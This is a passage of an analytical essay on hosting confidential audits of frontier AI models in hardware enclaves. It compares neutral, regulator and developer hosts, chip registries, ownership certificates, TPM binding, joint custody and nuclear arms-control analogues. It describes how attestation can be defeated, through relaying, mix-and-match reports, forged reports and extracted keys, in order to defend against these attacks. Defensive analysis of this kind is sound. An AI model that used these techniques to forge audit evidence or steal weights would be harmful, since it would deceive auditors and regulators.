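A company that sells only enclaves seems to have the strongest motive to protect them. Tinfoil (2026) says that it runs every model it serves inside an enclave, so a proven betrayal could end its business. It has fewer conflicts of interest than a large cloud provider, but its partners in measuring the cost of enclaves include Meta, which develops its own models.

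Tinfoil's software supported a 2026 test by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test on Tinfoil's website, so it is a seller's account. Pour Demain wanted to let evaluators study what happens inside a model without letting them copy its weights. It ran GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in protected mode. It read the model's internals with vllm-lens, an open tool from Britain's AI Security Institute.

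The protected mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the difference to how the main processor directs the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it on the GPU with a single command. The tool runs small pieces of code that copy out the model's internal values at each layer. A replay skips that code, so the software has to turn recording off and send the instructions one at a time. The protected mode encrypts the connection between the processor and the GPU, so every additional exchange adds delay.

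They also give timings for a model that they don't name.

| Setup | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with recording | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

Most of the delay comes from turning off the recording and attaching the tool, which together make the model about 3.5 times slower on an unprotected machine. The enclave then adds 38% to that. An auditor that could accept the tool's delay could probably accept the enclave's too. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could keep most layers on the recording and slow down only the ones the auditor is studying.

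The size of the machine matters more than the delay for the choice of host. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter. A neutral party would need only one such server to audit a model of this size, though the largest commercial models would need more.

The test did not challenge Tinfoil's neutrality, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and no developer had to entrust the company with secret weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't identify the data center that held the GPUs. If a specialist company rents its servers, it is the launching party and the servers' owner is the host. The auditor would then have to examine the owner's interests as well, and might find that the owner is one of the cloud companies the auditor had hoped to avoid.

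### A dedicated facility

A non-profit or an international body could own a few servers and use them only for audits. Such a host would have no shareholders, no cloud customers and no model of its own. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), recommends a limited pilot facility. Its design combines enclaves with a standard interface that shows evaluators useful signals from inside the model but not its weights. The design also controls what data can leave, which limits how much anyone could reconstruct from those signals.

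The ICML paper offers three deployment topologies, or ways of setting up the system, so that as many developers as possible will take part. Each distributes trust differently. Offering a choice makes sense while audits are voluntary, since a developer that refuses one arrangement may accept another. But if developers can choose freely, those with the most to hide can choose the arrangement that gives them the most control. A regulator that relied on the results would have to decide which arrangements were acceptable for which decisions.

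The paper calls the underlying enclave technology ready for production but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. Calling the technology ready is reasonable for speed and isolation from hostile software, but not for protection from a hostile host. A dedicated facility would therefore need honest staff and good physical security as much as a cloud company does.

Several European proposals could lead to such a facility. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* suggests starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once they have proved feasible. Accredited third parties would carry out the audits, and an oversight function would certify the auditors. The same function could certify hosts by checking who owns them, who pays them and who can enter the building.

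OpenMined and Pour Demain planned a public event in November 2026 to propose a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance partner and a frontier developer. The announcement says that the remaining obstacle to deep audits is institutional design, but it doesn't list a host as a participant. It describes enclaves as locked even against the machine's owner, which may explain why the host seemed unimportant, but neither Intel nor AMD promises that much protection.

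Proposals for dividing responsibility for security also tend to leave out the host. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and sorted the risks of outside evaluation into seven categories, including model theft, manipulation of the model and access that continues after it should end. They assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. A neutral host would need its own list of duties, and someone would have to be liable if it failed to carry them out.

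Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for something closer to a working site. Lucid, which sells verification technology, wants to equip two servers with eight H100s each and check claims about where the computation runs, what it is for, and which model is loaded. Together the servers would have 1,280 GB of GPU memory, just enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Independent attackers would try to defeat the checks, and their results would be public. Those results would show auditors how much the equipment can withstand, but not whether the site's own staff might be willing to attack it during a real audit.

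Funding is a weak point for any non-profit host. It would need money for guards and for new servers every few years, and AI companies are the most obvious donors. Google supported the work of Hurel and colleagues, for example, though their report says that its views are not necessarily Google's. Such support would be a more serious problem for a facility that held the tests for Google's next model. It would be safer for a regulator to charge all developers a fixed fee and pass the money to the host regardless of audit results.

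An international body could also have some legal protection from its host country. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has agreements with Switzerland and France under which their officials can't enter its premises without permission. A similar agreement for an audit facility would make it harder for the host government to order an attack on the machine. Employees from member states could still work secretly for their own governments, and those governments would have more to gain from a frontier model's weights than most companies would.

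## Can an outsider prove which building the machine is in?

Suppose a developer and an auditor agree to hold their audit in a neutral company's data center. The developer, as the launching party, rents a server there and starts the enclave. The auditor then receives an attestation report, which shows that a genuine Intel chip started the agreed software but not where that chip is. The developer could have started the same software in its own building, where its engineers can attach an interposer, and set up the rented server to forward the auditor's messages there. The auditor would then send its tests to the developer's machine while believing that the machine was in the neutral company's data center.

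Security researchers call this relaying. The auditor can't detect it from the network address, because its messages do go to the neutral company's address first. *Mind the Gap*, an essay from Flashbots, the company that operates BuilderNet, says the attestation looks identical whether the server is in a large cloud company's data center or in a garage. The party that starts the enclave is best placed to relay messages, so an auditor that rented the server could also relay the developer's weights to its own basement.

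The enclave reached through the relay runs the agreed software and may work perfectly. Sakurai argues that redirecting a connection from one such enclave to another is dangerous only if someone can physically attack the second machine. The parties agreed on a host to guard against that risk.

The verifier could try to measure the machine's distance by timing its answers, since answers from farther away take longer to arrive. *Proof of Cloud* rejects this method because network delays are too irregular, and rejects satellite or mobile-phone positioning because it would require extra hardware. Relaying to a building 50 km away would also add only about half a millisecond to each exchange, since a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond.

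The main proposals therefore establish who owns or manages the machine instead of measuring its location. The verifier has to assume that the owner or manager keeps it in a guarded building.

### Lists of approved chips

Each server processor that supports enclaves has its own chip ID, which a verifier can read from the attestation evidence. Responding to two of the 2025 interposer attacks, Intel said owners could use their machines' certificates to show which machines they control.

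Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, had already proposed that cloud companies publish the chip IDs of their servers. They also considered two more demanding options. An outside body could certify where each machine is and install equipment that detects intruders, or the chip makers could extend their protection to cover physical attacks. They thought the chip makers were less likely to act, because that would take new enclave designs. Publishing the IDs takes little effort, but they concede it doesn't increase trust in the cloud company, since users still rely on it to prevent physical attacks.

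Google now runs such a list for customers who use Intel's TDX. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a tool that takes the chip ID from an attestation report and downloads the matching record from a public registry. The record gives the machine's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. In Google's example, the location is "us-central1" and the date is 17 February 2026. The location is a cloud region in Iowa, so it doesn't identify a building, and the date doesn't show when anyone last saw the machine.

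The tool also checks that the report contains a fingerprint of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number. This prevents somebody from presenting a report from another customer's virtual machine. But the hypervisor supplies that fingerprint, and an attacker who runs their own hypervisor could copy it, so the check is useful only together with the registry.

Flashbots has added Google's registry to its verification software, where the check takes a single web request. Flashbots would prefer a standard that any host could adopt. It still includes the hosting company among the parties users must trust.

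An audit needs a much shorter list than Google's. If the verifier accepts any chip in a large registry, someone who steals just one chip's attestation key can forge reports from anywhere. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, accepting only one named chip would cut the chance that an accepted chip is compromised from 63% to 0.01%. The host would have to reserve the server containing that chip for the audit and tell both sides the chip ID beforehand. If the host moved the audit to another server, the chip ID would change and both sides would have to check again.

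A developer might not want the public to know where its weights are. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it. The machine could prove that its chip is on an approved list without disclosing which cloud company owns it. The auditor should still know the host's name, since it has to examine the host's interests, but the public log of results could omit the name.

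### Certificates from the machine's owner

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, replaces the public list with a certificate for each machine. The organization that manages the machines signs the certificates, and no enclave certifies another.

1. An administrator reads the chip ID from the attestation report or from the chip maker's certificate, and checks the chip maker's signature on it.
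2. The administrator puts the chip ID in a new certificate and signs it with the organization's key.
3. The verifier later checks the machine's attestation in the usual way, then checks the organization's certificate.
4. The verifier accepts the machine if both contain the same chip ID.

A report relayed from a machine elsewhere fails the last step because that machine has a different chip ID. A report forged with a key from an unlisted machine also fails, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. Sakurai uses the chip ID rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every security update.

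The scheme works on Intel and AMD servers, and Sakurai also tested it on an emulated version of Arm's enclaves. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and registering a machine took 6 or 7, so the delay is no reason for an audit to skip it.

Any organization can issue these certificates, including a regulator or a non-profit. In a similar system, AMD supplies a registered cloud company's machines with a special attestation key, so their reports identify the company. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as restricting this to cloud companies, which would exclude a government facility or a small site built for audits.

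Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a draft format, and Intel has published free software for creating and checking the statements. The signer and the owner can be different organizations, so an auditor has to check both names, particularly if a specialist enclave company signs for servers it only rents.

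### When an endorser fails

If someone compromises a machine that has a TEE Anchor certificate, the organization can add the certificate to a revocation list without waiting for the chip maker. Verifiers that fetch the new list will then reject the machine. This depends on the organization noticing the attack, which may have left no trace.

Theft of the organization's signing key would be worse, because the thief could certify a server in their own basement. Verifiers would have to stop accepting the key, and the organization would have to reissue every certificate that depends on it. Bronk and colleagues suggest using separate keys for different groups of machines, so that the organization can cancel one key without affecting the other groups. A neutral host should guard its signing key at least as well as its servers, because a developer that wanted to cheat could bribe the employee who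 controls the key to certify the developer's own server, without anyone having to attach an interposer in the neutral building.

An honest signature also doesn't guarantee that the machine stays where it was. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a workshop paper with the same title as the Flashbots essay, describes a data center operator that takes an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine continues to pass the check until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Intel's POE format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default, so a server removed the day after its endorsement could keep passing for almost five years.

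Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter endorsement periods and resetting the machine's identity when it changes owner. The reset makes the old endorsement useless. A host helping an attacker would skip the reset, so an auditor should insist on an endorsement that expires soon after the audit.

The opposite problem arises if an attacker extracts the key before the machine enters the building. For example, a developer could copy a server's attestation key and then donate the server to a neutral facility. The facility would certify the chip honestly, but the developer could still forge reports that pass the chip ID check. Sakurai leaves defending against supply-chain attacks to the organization, and suggests resetting an Intel machine's identity on arrival. A neutral host would be safer if it also bought its own servers from an ordinary dealer.

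### A second security chip

*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a system that takes evidence from a second chip in the same server. This security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records fingerprints of the software a computer loads as it starts. It has its own permanent key and can sign these records. In DCEA, the cloud company certifies that the key belongs to a machine in one of its data centers, so it vouches for the server while Intel vouches for the processor inside.

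Two genuine signatures don't prove that the chips are in the same server. An attacker could run the enclave in a basement, rent a server from the cloud company, and present the basement machine's Intel report with the rented server's TPM record. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a mix-and-match attack. The version of DCEA for a customer who rents a whole server is meant to prevent it as follows.

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, a program that gives each virtual machine its own software version of the chip. The physical TPM stores these measurements.
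2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the stored measurements match an approved set. The physical TPM signs a fingerprint of this key.
3. The enclave puts the same fingerprint in its attestation report, which it gets signed with the Intel processor's attestation key.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which both the Intel report and the virtual TPM's record have to include. It checks the signatures, confirms that the key fingerprints match, and compares the startup measurements that appear in both records.

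In a simple relay, the enclave's report contains the fingerprint of one virtual TPM's key but the record comes from a different virtual TPM, so the verifier rejects the pair. If the attacker changes the hypervisor or the virtual TPM to hide this, the startup measurements change and the signing key stops working. The verifier needs the keys as well as the measurements, because two servers with the same software produce the same measurements.

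Flashbots adds that the verifier can set a time limit for answers, so a long relay would show up as a delay. A short relay would probably go undetected. A physical TPM takes about 0.55 seconds to sign a record, and that time varies between attempts, so half a millisecond of extra travel would be lost in the variation.

*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that relays fail, but the proof assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the hardware or forge an Intel signature. TEE.fail showed that someone who owns a server can forge one. Such an attacker could rent a cloud server, get a genuine record from its virtual TPM, and write that TPM's key fingerprint into a forged Intel report. The four steps wouldn't expose this unless the verifier also checked the chip ID in the report against the cloud company's list. DCEA should therefore supplement such a list rather than replace it.

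### Renting a virtual machine or a whole server

DCEA also has a simpler version for customers who rent an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The cloud company runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and issues the TPM's certificate. The verifier compares the virtual TPM's record with the Intel report, but *Proof of Cloud* acknowledges that this binding depends more on the company's integrity than on hardware. Phala, which sells enclave software, already uses a similar combination of TDX and Google's virtual TPM in one of its products.

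The version for whole servers suits an audit in which the developer or the auditor rents the machine and distrusts the other. Whoever rents a whole server installs its hypervisor and can intercept messages between the enclave and the TPM, so relaying is easiest on these servers. The physical TPM lets the other side check which hypervisor is running. This check also helps against attacks in which a modified hypervisor spies on an enclave, which chip lists and ownership certificates don't address.

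The measured delays are too small to matter in an audit that lasts hours. On Google Cloud, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to sign, the TDX report took 0.05 seconds and comparing the records took 0.2 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. On a whole server, the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and the TDX report 1.1 seconds, for a total of about 1.9 seconds if the steps run one after another.

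Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies that *Proof of Cloud* examined (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OVH), only Google fully supported both versions. DCEA needs a record of software loaded after startup, which AMD's enclaves lack, so for now it requires Intel processors. Sakurai, whose scheme competes with DCEA, objects that a TPM is slow and adds weaknesses of its own. TPM-Fail, an attack published in 2020, targeted TPM attestation and needed no physical access.

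The cloud company still has to refrain from physical attacks, certify only TPMs that are in its own buildings, and keep them there. *Proof of Cloud* calls the data center a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" and argues that the company would lose far more in reputation and revenue from an attack than it could gain. That may be true of a host with no stake in the audit, but it is doubtful for one that owns a large share of the developer.

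### Registries with outside witnesses

In the schemes described so far, the machine's owner usually vouches for it, or chooses who does. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that work on enclaves and blockchains, is trying to involve outsiders. Its members maintain a shared registry that links chip IDs to physical locations. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the registry as public and append-only, meaning members can add entries but can't quietly rewrite old ones.

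According to Sakurai, a machine can qualify if members visit it in person, attach radio tags that reveal tampering, or collect evidence such as a DCEA record. New entries require a majority vote. Sakurai describes this as expensive for an organization that only wants to identify its own fleet. That assessment is reasonable for a bank with thousands of servers, but an AI audit may need only one, so sending two or three witnesses would cost little compared with the rest of the work.

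A visit shows only where the machine was that day. The evidence also varies in quality, because a majority of the members could approve an entry without anyone having seen the machine. A verifier should therefore ask how the members checked a particular server.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main weakness for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX | Google controls the list |
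| AMD's company keys | AMD and the cloud company | AMD servers of registered cloud companies | Other hosts probably can't use it |
| Intel's POE | Any signer the verifier accepts | Intel servers | A machine can leave before the endorsement expires |
| TEE Anchor | The organization that manages the machine | Intel and AMD servers, and later Arm | Anyone with the signing key can certify any machine |
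| DCEA | Intel and the cloud company | Intel TDX servers with a suitable TPM | It also needs a chip list if the attacker can forge Intel reports |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of its members | Machines the members have approved | The machine can move after the check |

### If a neutral party hosts

These schemes are most useful with a neutral host. The developer and the auditor may each want to relay the audit to a machine it controls, and a neutral host has no reason of its own to help either of them. If a company with no ties to Google had its model audited on Google's cloud, the audit could use Google's registry today. If the developer rented a whole server there, the auditor could also ask for DCEA. A small non-profit facility could issue TEE Anchor certificates or Intel's endorsements for its few machines.

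Ownership certificates can also reveal a host that nobody has mentioned. If an auditor hires a specialist enclave company and the chip ID is in Google's registry, Google has physical control of the server.

The neutral company could still falsely certify a machine, or attack one that it certified truthfully. The auditor can make false certificates riskier by requiring the host to publish each one before the audit, so that the employee who signed it can't later remove the evidence. Publishing certificates doesn't protect a truthfully certified machine from attack.

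### If a regulator hosts

When the regulator hosts the hardware, the developer needs proof of the machine's location because it is about to send its weights there. A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen attestation key to pose as the regulator's machine and request the key that decrypts the weights. If the developer releases the decryption key only to chips the regulator has certified, a thief can't get it with an attestation key stolen from any other chip.

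A regulator with two or three servers would not need a full certificate system. The developer's engineers could visit, read the chip IDs, and program the key server to accept only those chips. DCEA would add little, since the regulator would normally have to certify its own TPMs. A witness from outside the government could confirm that the servers were in the promised building. The developer might value this if it suspected that the regulator would send the model's weights to an intelligence agency.

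The regulator could still move a server after the visit or certify a second one somewhere else. A developer that insists on particular chips can stop the regulator from substituting a second machine, but not from attaching an interposer to the first, because the chip ID would stay correct throughout the attack.

### If the developer hosts

When the developer owns the building, proof of the machine's location adds little to what the auditor already knows. In the Gemini pilot, a record in Google's registry would have confirmed that the server belonged to Google. This would have helped the auditors rule out an attack by an outsider, or by a rogue Google employee with a server at home, but Google as a company could still have attacked a server in the registry.

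TEE Anchor fails in the same way, because a developer that extracts the attestation key from a certified server can forge reports with the right chip ID. Under DCEA, the developer would also need a matching TPM record, but it could get a genuine one from the same server and write the TPM's key fingerprint into the forged report. Even if the Alliance's members had inspected the server the week before, they would only have confirmed that it was in the building where the developer could attack it.

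A signed certificate would not help much in court either, because it states that the developer owns the machine, which would be true even if the developer had forged the whole audit. The auditor could demand a signed promise that nobody has tampered with the server, and a false promise might count as fraud. But no current attestation report would show whether the developer had kept that promise.

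*Proof of Cloud* suggests that an outside certifier could vouch for hardware on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident cases and records from intrusion detectors. This would address the right problem, as long as the developer controlled neither the detectors nor their records. Ownership certificates and registries don't show whether anyone has tampered with the hardware.

A developer that rents its servers is in a different position, because the cloud company would certify them. The developer couldn't certify a machine of its own and would need the cloud company's help to attack a rented one. After the audit, users of the Cambridge protocol confirm that the public service runs the audited model. If they also required a chip that an outside cloud company had certified, the developer couldn't forge that confirmation with a key from its own server. Google's users would gain much less,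 because Google would be certifying the servers that run its own model.

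## Can joint custody make the host matter less?

Certificates and registries can't show whether anyone has opened a server, so the developer and the auditor could watch it themselves. Under joint custody, neither can reach the server without the other's knowledge. Someone still owns the building, but an owner who wants to attach an interposer has to get past the other side's locks and cameras.

The two sides might put the server in a cage with two locks and keep one key each. They would install the server together from a written plan, seal and film its case, inspect it before and after the audit, and destroy its storage at the end.

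| Measure | Harm it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cage with two locks | One side attaching an interposer alone, to read secrets or change the score | Somebody reaches the server through the floor or along its cables |
| Cameras | Secret work on the server | The host cuts the picture or plays back an old recording |
| Tamper-evident seals | Opening the case unnoticed | The host copies the seal, or gets in where there is none |
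| Agreed installation | Hidden devices and wrong cabling | The alteration is inside a chip |
| Inspection before and after | Interposers and swapped parts | The host removed the interposer earlier, after copying a key |
| Destruction of storage | Recovery of weights or tests after the audit | Somebody copied them, or the key to them, during the audit |

Seals and cameras can reveal an intrusion but not prevent it. In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals and obstructed the surveillance equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. It then announced that it would expel the last two inspectors. The inspectors' equipment had revealed the breach, but nobody could undo it.

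A broken seal is more useful against a false score than against theft. An auditor that finds one can discard the result and start again, but a developer whose weights are in a regulator's building learns only that the regulator may already have them. To protect the weights, opening the cage would have to cut the server's power immediately, which would erase the decryption key from its memory, but a technician could then end the audit by accident.

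The auditor should bring its own cameras and store the recordings outside the building. To make it harder for anyone to pass off old footage as live, it could place a screen in view of the cameras that shows random numbers it has just chosen.

Destroying the storage can conflict with the final inspection. An auditor would like to take the server to its own laboratory, but a developer won't let hardware that held its weights leave. If the developer shreds everything first, it may also shred any evidence of tampering. The two sides could examine the circuit boards and memory slots together, then destroy the disks and every chip that keeps data without power. Even a small chip could hold a key that unlocks the weights, since the key may be only 32 bytes long.

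### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A country that gives up plutonium from its weapons has to let foreign inspectors confirm what is in a closed container. Measuring the plutonium's radiation would confirm the contents but could also reveal how the weapon works. In this field, the host is the country that owns the plutonium and the building.

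In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to find a method. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work, describes it in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). The parties concluded that every measurement they could think of might reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

They therefore put the instrument behind an information barrier, equipment and procedures that release only an agreed answer. Neutron and gamma-ray detectors measure the container, and a computer compares the results with public thresholds. The computer checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The inspectors see only a pass or a fail. An enclave that publishes one overall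 score and keeps the weights hidden works on the same principle.

The inspectors need to know that a "pass" comes from the plutonium and not from a hidden switch. Checking this is called authentication, which Tolk (2007) defines as confirming that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results. The host needs certification, which checks that the instrument doesn't leak information, for example through a concealed radio transmitter.

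Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012). Doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. Whoever goes last could plant something the other side will never see.

Joint custody is harder in an AI audit than in a nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors bring no secrets of their own, so only the host has to certify that the equipment doesn't leak. In a double-blind AI audit, both the tests and the weights are secret, so each side has to check that the machine reports accurate results and that it doesn't leak.

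### Who supplied the instruments

Under the Trilateral Initiative, every instrument had to come from the host country and be certified by that country's security officials. The IAEA couldn't use its usual authentication methods under these limits, and Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

The parties planned two safeguards. The IAEA would receive plutonium samples that should pass or fail each test, so inspectors could try out the instrument. A watchdog circuit would switch the instrument off if anyone opened it. But the host's officials would also certify the samples, and a rigged instrument could behave correctly whenever it detected a test sample.

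The initiative ended in 2002, after new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Its final report, quoted in Shea's later article *The Trilateral Initiative*, said the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was too optimistic, or at least covered only problems of principle. Shea wrote that significant practical issues remained, and he named authentication as one of them at a seminar described in *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report by VCDNP, a Vienna disarmament centre. No country negotiated an agreement to use the system.

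Britain and Norway tried joint supply instead. They began designing an information barrier together in 2007, and in 2009 each built a prototype from the agreed design. Their paper for a treaty conference, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes a portable, battery-powered box of ordinary commercial components. The box only checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold. The engineers wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in instructions closer to the machine's own, to see which version was easier to authenticate.

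The box measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. In 2015, after eight years of work, Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. An AI server is far more complicated than the box, and neither party to an audit designed its chips.

In December 2010 the two countries also rehearsed an inspection at a British nuclear weapons site, with British staff as the host and Norwegians as the inspectors. According to the UK–Norway Initiative's slides about the exercise, *The United Kingdom* (2012), the inspectors wanted to bring their own equipment to test seals on a weapon container. The host insisted on supplying and attaching the seals, but let the inspectors choose among them at random and check them afterward.

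Random choice partly made up for the host's control of the supply. But the host refused to explain how the container was built, so the inspectors couldn't tell whether a seal would reveal an intrusion. Fire and explosives rules limited how many inspectors could enter. They completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

An auditor that puts seals on a server could have the same problem. It would need drawings that show every opening in the case, which the manufacturer or a cloud company might consider confidential. It should also settle the procedure well before the visit, because Norway and the United Kingdom found that a cautious host tends to restrict improvised visits so heavily that they achieve little.

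In another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement, and the inspectors provide the program that runs on it. An enclave in a developer's data center already allows a similar division, with the auditor's software running on the developer's machine, but the developer could still have altered the hardware.

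### Let the inspector choose

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos, suggest a way for both sides to gain confidence in one instrument.

1. The two sides design it together and exclude any component that either of them doesn't fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
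4. The inspectors take their own copy apart and compare it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy in the host's building.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has approved every copy before one is chosen, so it doesn't need to examine the chosen one again. The copies that leave the country have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets. For the same reason, an AI auditor should take away its sample servers before any weights arrive.

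Suppose a host offers 20 identical servers and has secretly altered 2 of them. The auditor picks 5 at random and dismantles them. It misses both altered servers only if both are among the other 15, and the chance of that is

15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 55%.

The auditor therefore has about a 45% chance of finding an altered server. If it finds none, it picks one of the remaining 15 for the audit, with a 2 in 15 chance of choosing an altered one. The chance that it finds nothing and then uses an altered server is 55% × 2/15, or about 7%.

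The host can decide how many servers to alter, and the audit may need more than one server. The table compares an audit on one server with an audit on ten. As before, the auditor has already dismantled 5 of the 20 servers. In the last two columns, the host succeeds if the auditor finds nothing and at least one altered server ends up in the audit.

| Servers altered | Chance that the auditor finds one | Host succeeds, one server used | Host succeeds, ten servers used |
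|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 8% | 39% |
| 5 | 81% | 6% | 19% |

Against an audit on one server, the host has at most an 8% chance of success, and only if it accepts a 60% risk of exposure. Few companies would take that risk. An audit on ten servers is much easier to attack if the servers share a decryption key, because the host can get a 50% chance of success by dismantling a single server. Dismantling more of the 20 would raise its risk of exposure without improving that chance.

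Choosing from a bigger fleet helps more. If the auditor dismantles 5 servers from a fleet of 10,000 and uses 10 others, a host that has altered one server has a 0.1% chance of success. To raise that chance to about 38%, the host would have to alter about 1,000 servers, which would be hard to keep secret.

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a larger gap than AI auditors can. Shea explains that the Trilateral Initiative's experts planned their samples on the assumption that a country would have to divert about 1% of the monitored material to gain a strategic advantage. In an AI audit spread over many machines, one altered server in 10,000 could be enough to compromise the audit if the auditor happened to choose it.

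All these figures assume that dismantling a server always reveals the alteration. That assumption is reasonable for an interposer but doubtful for a change inside a chip. Cankaya's MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

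The assumption fails completely if the host has already copied the servers' attestation keys, because copying them leaves no trace. To guard against this, the auditor would have to watch the chosen server start from a disk that both sides had checked, and connect to it by a cable visible from end to end. The host would then have little opportunity to substitute another program or machine and hide the change with a forged report.

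Choosing the server also protects the auditor only while the auditor watches it. If the host can get to the server overnight, the auditor's method of picking it no longer matters.

MacArthur and colleagues make two further assumptions that suit treaties better than audits. They consider only parties that are committed to the agreement, and they expect the host of one inspection to be the inspector in a later one, which discourages it from abusing its position. Audits lack this deterrent because a regulator never submits a model of its own for the developer to inspect. The developer's best protection is its right to reject the design of the equipment, which it would lose if the law made the audit compulsory on the regulator's terms.

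### What the AI proposals borrow

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, ask how states could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to be strong enough to work alone:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, devices that record the data passing between chips
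- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Enclaves belong to the first layer. The next two resemble the nuclear instruments, because they depend on equipment that both sides have vetted. To analyse what the equipment records, states would need small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Baker and colleagues say these clusters still have to be built, as do tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

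The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, and they would suit an audit because an attack that leaves no trace on the hardware still has witnesses. A regulator could offer protection and a reward to any employee of the host who reports tampering. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a scheme has and how loyal they are. Secretly training a large model takes many people, but two or three engineers could attach an interposer to one server.

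Cankaya assumes the two sides are rival states and makes physical security a precondition for everything else. Seals and cryptographic keys inside chips count only as extra layers, because Cankaya doubts that unguarded hardware can soon, if ever, be made fully tamper-evident against a very capable opponent. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, and the cables of the monitoring equipment. Inspectors would check random samples of the seals and simple optical parts from time to time.

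Cankaya also draws on the nuclear work, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. In Cankaya's account, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working paper therefore proposes using at least three computers instead of a shared trusted processor, with one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The computers stand in an isolated room in the inspected party's data center. All receive the same data and run the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

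In an audit, the developer and the auditor would each bring a server they trust. A developer that owned the building could no longer invent a score, because the auditor's server would have to produce the same one. But the auditor's server would also have to read the weights, and the developer's server would have to read the tests. Cankaya relies on the isolated room to stop both from leaking, and tolerates practically no leakage to the inspecting side. So the arrangement protects the score better than a single enclave does, but protects both sides' secrets only as long as the room is secure.

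Sampling uses fewer resources in this design than in the nuclear one because inspectors check records of computations instead of machines. Each check takes some computing time but destroys nothing. With 300 random checks, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% of the records are false.

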